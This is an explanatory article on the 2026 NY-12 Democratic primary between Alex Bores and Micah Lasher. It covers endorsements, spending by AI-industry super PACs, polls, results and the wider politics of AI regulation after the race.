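Most of the city's Democratic establishment backed Lasher. Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg, all of whom he had worked for, endorsed him. So did the city comptroller, Mark Levine, the Manhattan borough president, Brad Hoylman-Sigal, and many of the district's influential Democratic clubs. Two candidates who had dropped out, Erik Bottcher and Liam Elkind, also supported him.

Carolyn Maloney, whom Nadler had beaten in 2022, backed Bores. The old rivalry between the two sides of Central Park carried over into the new race, with Nadler backing the assemblyman from the Upper West Side and Maloney the one from the Upper East Side. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, endorsed Schlossberg. Mayor Zohran Mamdani declined to endorse anyone, and The Verge Today (2026) noted that this made the primary less of a test of his influence than other New York races.

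Bores's main institutional support came from organized labor. District Council 37 (DC 37), which represents more than 150,000 workers, endorsed him in March, according to Our Town's *Alex Bores Picks Up Big Endorsement from DC 37 Union*. The United Federation of Teachers endorsed him in May, joining the state teachers' union and the City University of New York's faculty and staff union. City & State (2026) called this "a monopoly of support from educators across the state". The federation's president, Michael Mulgrew, praised Bores for demanding tighter AI regulation and said that "Big Tech billionaires and their super PAC" were trying to silence him.

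The New York State AFL-CIO, the state's main federation of unions, called Bores the labor movement's "clear choice" (New York State AFL-CIO, 2026). In the same statement, its president, Mario Cilento, said billionaires and large corporations "will outspend working people every time". That described this race poorly, because by mid-June the groups supporting Bores had spent more than the group attacking him, and one of his largest supporters was a billionaire.

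Our Revolution, a left-wing group that grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, endorsed Bores in *Alex Bores for Congress in NY-12*, calling him "a progressive fighter taking on corporate power." *The New Yorker* reported that he immediately disavowed the group's support because of its position on Israel. Bores and the other three leading candidates supported continued weapons sales to Israel, although Schlossberg wanted to limit them to defensive weapons.

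### The charge that Bores would answer to his backers

As the money for Bores grew, his rivals adopted an argument that Leading the Future was already making. Fortune (2026) reported that at a televised debate on 4 June, Lasher said Bores was not telling voters about Anthropic, "which is spending a million dollars to elect him", or about a crypto billionaire who was spending $3.5 million. Schlossberg argued that the AI rules Bores wanted would give the tech industry too much power, and called them the industry's "dream come true". He also said Bores was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

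Lasher's figures were imprecise. Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported about $3 million in support of Bores by then, and that committee, not Anthropic, was buying the ads. Larsen had pledged the $3.5 million, but his super PAC had reported spending only $1.9 million.

Bores replied, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" and accused his opponents of spreading "Trump disinformation" from inside the party. He gave a better answer in a statement to Brown and colleagues. He said the race had started with AI donors pledging $10 million to stop him, and that supporters of regulation, from teachers to tech workers, had then united against those donors. He described the contest as "one ideology versus another" rather than a fight between companies.

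Bores had passed the RAISE Act months before any of these groups spent money on his race, so the money can't explain why he wrote it. Schlossberg's claim also fits the act badly. Large companies sometimes welcome regulation that smaller competitors can't afford to comply with, but the act's heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers, including Anthropic. Rules like these could still cost Anthropic less than its rivals if it already does more of what they require.

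The rivals reasonably worried that $19 million in support might influence Bores if he were elected, since he himself argued that large sums from industry donors could frighten members of Congress away from regulating AI. By law he could not direct the super PACs' spending, but he could have asked them publicly to stay out.

Opponents could also criticize Bores's own fundraising. City & State (2026) reported that only 16 percent of the $2.2 million he raised in 2025 came from Manhattan, compared with 41 percent for Schlossberg and 68 percent for Lasher. Most of his early money therefore came from people who could not vote for him, though that doesn't show that he would neglect the district.

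### How far Lasher and Bores differed on AI

Lasher had backed AI regulation as a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act in the Assembly, but WYSU pointed out that the industry did not target him for it. When Naaman Zhou of *The New Yorker* asked Bores to name a policy disagreement with Lasher, Bores could not name one.

Bores had done more on AI than Lasher, having written the act and published detailed AI proposals for Congress. A voter who cared mainly about AI had good reason to prefer him, because a member who knows the subject and makes it a priority can do more than one who only votes for AI rules. Lasher's supporters could include people who wanted AI rules but cared more about experience in government, and they would not give up much by choosing him.

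Carson seemed to agree. He wanted Bores to win, but a week before the vote he told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way." Policy alone therefore can't easily explain how much his network spent. It can't easily explain Leading the Future's spending either. That group had opposed the original RAISE Act but accepted the amended version, and it was now spending millions to defeat one supporter of the act in a race that another supporter was likely to win.

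Both networks were probably spending mostly to send a message. White told Michigan Public that "one fairly junior congressperson" was unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI law in the next couple of years. She expected whichever super PAC won to use the victory as a kind of threat to other candidates.

### The polls

In March, each AI network gave Transformer a poll that favored its side. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First Action's poll showed Bores narrowly ahead, while Leading the Future's showed him 12 points behind Schlossberg. A poll by George Conway's campaign also showed Schlossberg ahead. The table compares these three polls with a later one by Emerson College, whose polling center does not work for the candidates. Candidate figures are percentages of likely Democratic primary voters.

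| Sponsor | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 22–25 February | 300 | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| Public First Action | 26–27 February | 608 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| Conway campaign | 25 February–2 March | 500 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| Emerson College | 16–17 May | 425 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |

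The two networks' polls were only days apart but differed by nine points on Bores and 13 on Lasher. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points between samples of these sizes, so the pollsters must have used different methods. Who they count as a likely voter, how they weight the answers and what they ask before the main question can each change the result.

Sponsors can also withhold bad results, so the polls that reach reporters tend to favor their sponsors even when the pollsters did honest work. Both networks had an obvious interest in the results. Carson used his side's poll to argue that Bores still led after nearly $2 million in attack ads, while Leading the Future's poll suggested that he was far behind. Conway's poll gave a similar result for Bores to Leading the Future's, which is some support for the lower number, but Conway was also running against him.

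Polls in April and May showed a contest between Lasher and Bores with no clear leader. A Honan Strategy Group poll of 300 likely voters in late April had Lasher ahead, 28 percent to 19. A GQR poll of 500 in mid-May had Bores ahead, 26 to 23. Emerson's poll had Lasher ahead by two points, well within its margin of error of 4.8 points, with nearly a third of voters undecided. Emerson's was the last major public poll before the primary, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent most of its $15 million afterward, so no published poll measured how that advertising affected support for Bores.

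## The June 2026 vote and its aftermath

Lasher received 41,940 of the 107,890 votes in the certified count, or 38.9 percent. Bores received 37,637, or 34.9 percent, and lost by 4,303. Schlossberg came third with 11,719. Nina Schwalbe, who had received much less press coverage than the four leading candidates, finished fourth with 7,819, ahead of George Conway with 6,588.

If 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen Bores instead, Bores would have won. That is about 2 percent of the people who voted, few enough that any of several things could have decided the race, including the Palantir ads, Nadler's endorsement and Bloomberg's $10 million.

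### The West Side and the rest

Lasher owed his 4,303-vote win over Bores to the West Side. He led by 6,293 votes in Assembly Districts 67 and 69, which include his Upper West Side base, while Bores led by 1,990 votes across the other six Assembly districts that recorded votes.

Local loyalty is the obvious explanation. Lasher represented the 69th district in the Assembly and had Nadler's endorsement. Bores had a base too, since the other six districts include the 73rd, his own seat on the East Side, but Lasher got a bigger lead from his. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) said the result predictably came down to the two assemblymen from opposite sides of Central Park.

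The district totals can't show how the ads affected the vote. Television and online ads reached both sides of Central Park, so if the Palantir ad lowered Bores's share by three points everywhere, he would still have done better in the east than in the west. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar neighborhoods where people saw different numbers of ads, or interview the same voters before and after the ads ran.

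The vote totals are also a poor measure of how much AI mattered to voters. A West Side voter who worried about AI could choose Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and an East Side voter with no interest in AI could choose Bores because he was already her assemblyman.

### Two speeches

The Associated Press called the race shortly after 10 p.m., and by 10:13 Bores was conceding at a hotel on Lexington Avenue. When someone began to boo Lasher's name, Bores laughed it off and called his rival a dedicated public servant.

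He also told the crowd, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. He said that some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to make an example of him. A week earlier, he had argued that his victory would prove to other politicians that they could run on AI. After losing, he had good reason to say that the race had been about more than AI.

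Lasher said his main goal in Congress was to "revamp and recharge" the Democratic Party and help make it a real opposition. He then told the "two big AI companies" that had taken such an interest in the seat that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

### Did the industry make an example of Bores?

Leading the Future named Bores as a target and spent $8 million against him, and he lost. NOTUS counted the result as one of the group's first victories in a competitive election. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* reported that some people feared politicians would now be even more reluctant to regulate AI. Even the team at Guardrails, which campaigns against the AI industry's influence, wrote in a Common Dreams opinion article that the group's approach "may be working" and pointed to later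 wins in Arizona by candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

But Leading the Future did not celebrate. Its election-night statement left out Bores's name and promised support for candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, who said Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians no longer seemed to fear. Calvin's organization wants more regulation, so he would be expected to say this. More tellingly, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico anonymously that the group was unlikely to run such a negative campaign against anyone else, which would weaken its threat to other candidates.

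Targeting Bores also made the warning less clear, because the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, since Lasher backed a moratorium on data centers and might do the industry more harm. Ball overstated the difference between them, as Bores had also co-sponsored a moratorium bill.

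Some candidates were not deterred. Within a week of the primary, Abdul El-Sayed, who was running for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan, published an AI plan far stricter than anything Bores had proposed. It would create a federal agency to evaluate models before release and let the public elect or appoint a majority of each frontier AI company's board. Asked whether he expected the industry to retaliate, he said, "I'm just not afraid of them." His rival Mallory McMorrow had proposed an apprenticeship program in May, funded by a token tax much like the one in Bores's dividend plan.

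In Utah, the White House had pressed the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate on the same day that Bores lost, according to Axios. However, Karianne Lisonbee, another Utah legislator, lost to Representative Blake Moore that day after trying to make a large data center project a central issue in their race.

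These examples can't settle the question of deterrence, because a legislator who quietly decides not to write a bill leaves no record to count, unlike a candidate who publishes an AI plan. El-Sayed was also unlikely to be deterred, since the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had already spent more than $2 million supporting one of his opponents.

### Did the attacks nearly elect him?

Calvin gave Axios a different account of the race. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores did lose by a few thousand votes.

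Bores also had about $19 million in outside support and the backing of big unions, so his rise could have come from the attacks, that support or eight months of campaigning. He had raised $1.2 million on his first day, before anyone attacked him, so he probably would not have stayed in single digits for long even without the attacks.

Calvin's argument is strongest on money. If Leading the Future had not attacked Bores, Public First and Chris Larsen would have had much less reason to spend millions on him, and an $8 million attack that provokes $19 million in support is a bad bargain. Even so, the late spending for Bores didn't put him ahead of Lasher, who led by two points in Emerson's May poll and won by four. Bloomberg's money may have offset some of the effect.

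Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed all of this as spin. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. He has an interest too, but he was right that Bores's allies had spent their money to win the seat.

### What the two networks got

Kovacevich thought both networks had failed. He told Rogelberg that Public First wanted to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation, and it could not. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but got another supporter of AI regulation in his place.

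Brad Carson, Public First's co-leader, called the loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory". He said the campaign had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise, and he credited pressure from his super PACs with making OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. The fundraising claim is hard to dispute, since his side outspent its opponent by more than two to one, but the claim about OpenAI is less certain. OpenAI had other possible reasons to move away from a group known for fighting AI regulation. It had begun to support stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, and the White House had taken more interest in regulating those models. OpenAI declined to comment.

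Leading the Future did not fail completely, since it kept a candidate who would have made AI rules his priority out of Congress. But that seems a small return on $8 million, particularly since the effort also brought it a well-funded opponent.

Carson said he would welcome another fight like this one because it made AI safety a more prominent issue. Kovacevich doubted there would be one, and no other race in the rest of 2026 drew nearly as much from both sides.

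### Voters dislike AI but rank it low

A simpler reading is that most voters were not thinking about AI. Kovacevich told Rogelberg he was not convinced it was a top priority for them, and national surveys mostly support his view.

In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 percent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Seventy-seven percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans held this view, according to Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*. Bores often said that 80 percent of Americans wanted more regulation, well above Annenberg's figure.

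But people who dislike AI don't necessarily vote on it. When Blue Rose Research, the Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that a September poll of 1,502 registered voters put AI last of 13 issues they cared about. Who Decides, an organization that Bores launched that month, commissioned the poll. The poll also found that voters in both parties wanted the American public rather than Silicon Valley billionaires to decide AI's future, but few people would choose the billionaires when asked that question. The low ranking is more believable because Who Decides had good reason to hope for a higher one.

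Rankings like these probably understate the issue somewhat. Jobs and the cost of living are usually listed separately, and a voter who fears that AI will take her job or raise her electricity bill may choose one of those instead. People who never rank "AI" as a priority may also turn out to vote against a nearby data center that uses a lot of power and water. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger over data centers had also helped Democrats win.

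The surveys were national, so it is unclear how much of this applies to Manhattan Democrats. A low-ranked issue can still decide a primary when the candidates agree on everything voters rank higher, as they mostly did in NY-12. But Lasher also agreed with Bores on AI, so a voter who ranked it 29th could ignore it without giving anything up. The primary was therefore a poor test of whether voters would choose a candidate who supports AI regulation over one who opposes it.

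### Who Decides

Bores spent the summer talking about what he had learned. *The Politics and Politicking of AI with Assemblymember Alex Bores*, a Lawfare podcast from July (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026), covered what he had heard from voters about AI and whether everyday New Yorkers worried about technical matters such as models getting top scores on standard tests. In September he told Gioino that most voters already had an answer in mind on subjects like Medicare, but that on AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". That could reasonably explain the surveys, and it is a more hopeful explanation for him than indifference, since people who have not yet formed a view can still be persuaded.

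Bores launched Who Decides, a nonprofit, on 15 September with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. It had raised $10 million and aimed to raise another $20 million in 2027, ahead of the 2028 presidential election. It planned to work in 11 battleground states through organizations that Democrats there already trusted, rather than campaign under its own name. It would help each group develop its own AI agenda and then look for what Bores called "a shared floor" that all of them could support.

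The plan resembles how he passed the RAISE Act, which was backed by a coalition of 55 organizations whose interests ranged from AI policy to chatbots in schools. A coalition that broad is useful for passing one bill, but it may find it harder to agree on a national program, because groups that want to stop data centers don't necessarily want the same law as groups that want independent safety tests.

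Bores said he was not trying to outspend the industry but wished he had the resources to. Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million on hand at the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group planned to spend millions defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

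Bores said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and that sixteen members of Congress had done so in the week before the launch, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. All of them were Democrats, though Bores said he would talk to anyone. If his count is right, he kept his influence on artificial intelligence after losing the primary.

### The AI networks and Lasher in November

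According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), the two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) on the fight over Bores. Later filings put the Bores figure at about $23 million. After the primaries, the networks became much more careful, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

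Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the whole general election, mostly in safe seats. That was not much more than it had spent against Bores alone. Stan reported that it still had just over $20 million in the bank at the end.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center buildout. That fits the timing, but there is also a more ordinary explanation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes crypto super PACs as giving modest sums to candidates who are certain to win, which rewards friends and produces an impressive win rate. Leading the Future's leaders knew that method well from crypto. White found that candidates backed by crypto and AI groups won the safe races, but most of the groups' money in competitive races went to losers.

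Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, which was the most AI money spent on a candidate in a competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most of the Republicans it had supported in close races also lost. Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these Republicans might have lost regardless of who paid for their ads.

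Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Bores, however, told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Lasher won in November with about 77 percent of the vote, against 20 percent for the Republican, Caroline Shinkle. He had told West Side Spirit in June that Democrats needed a battle plan for a House majority, above all for oversight and investigations, and he will now serve in a Democratic majority. His term begins on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act's duties take effect.
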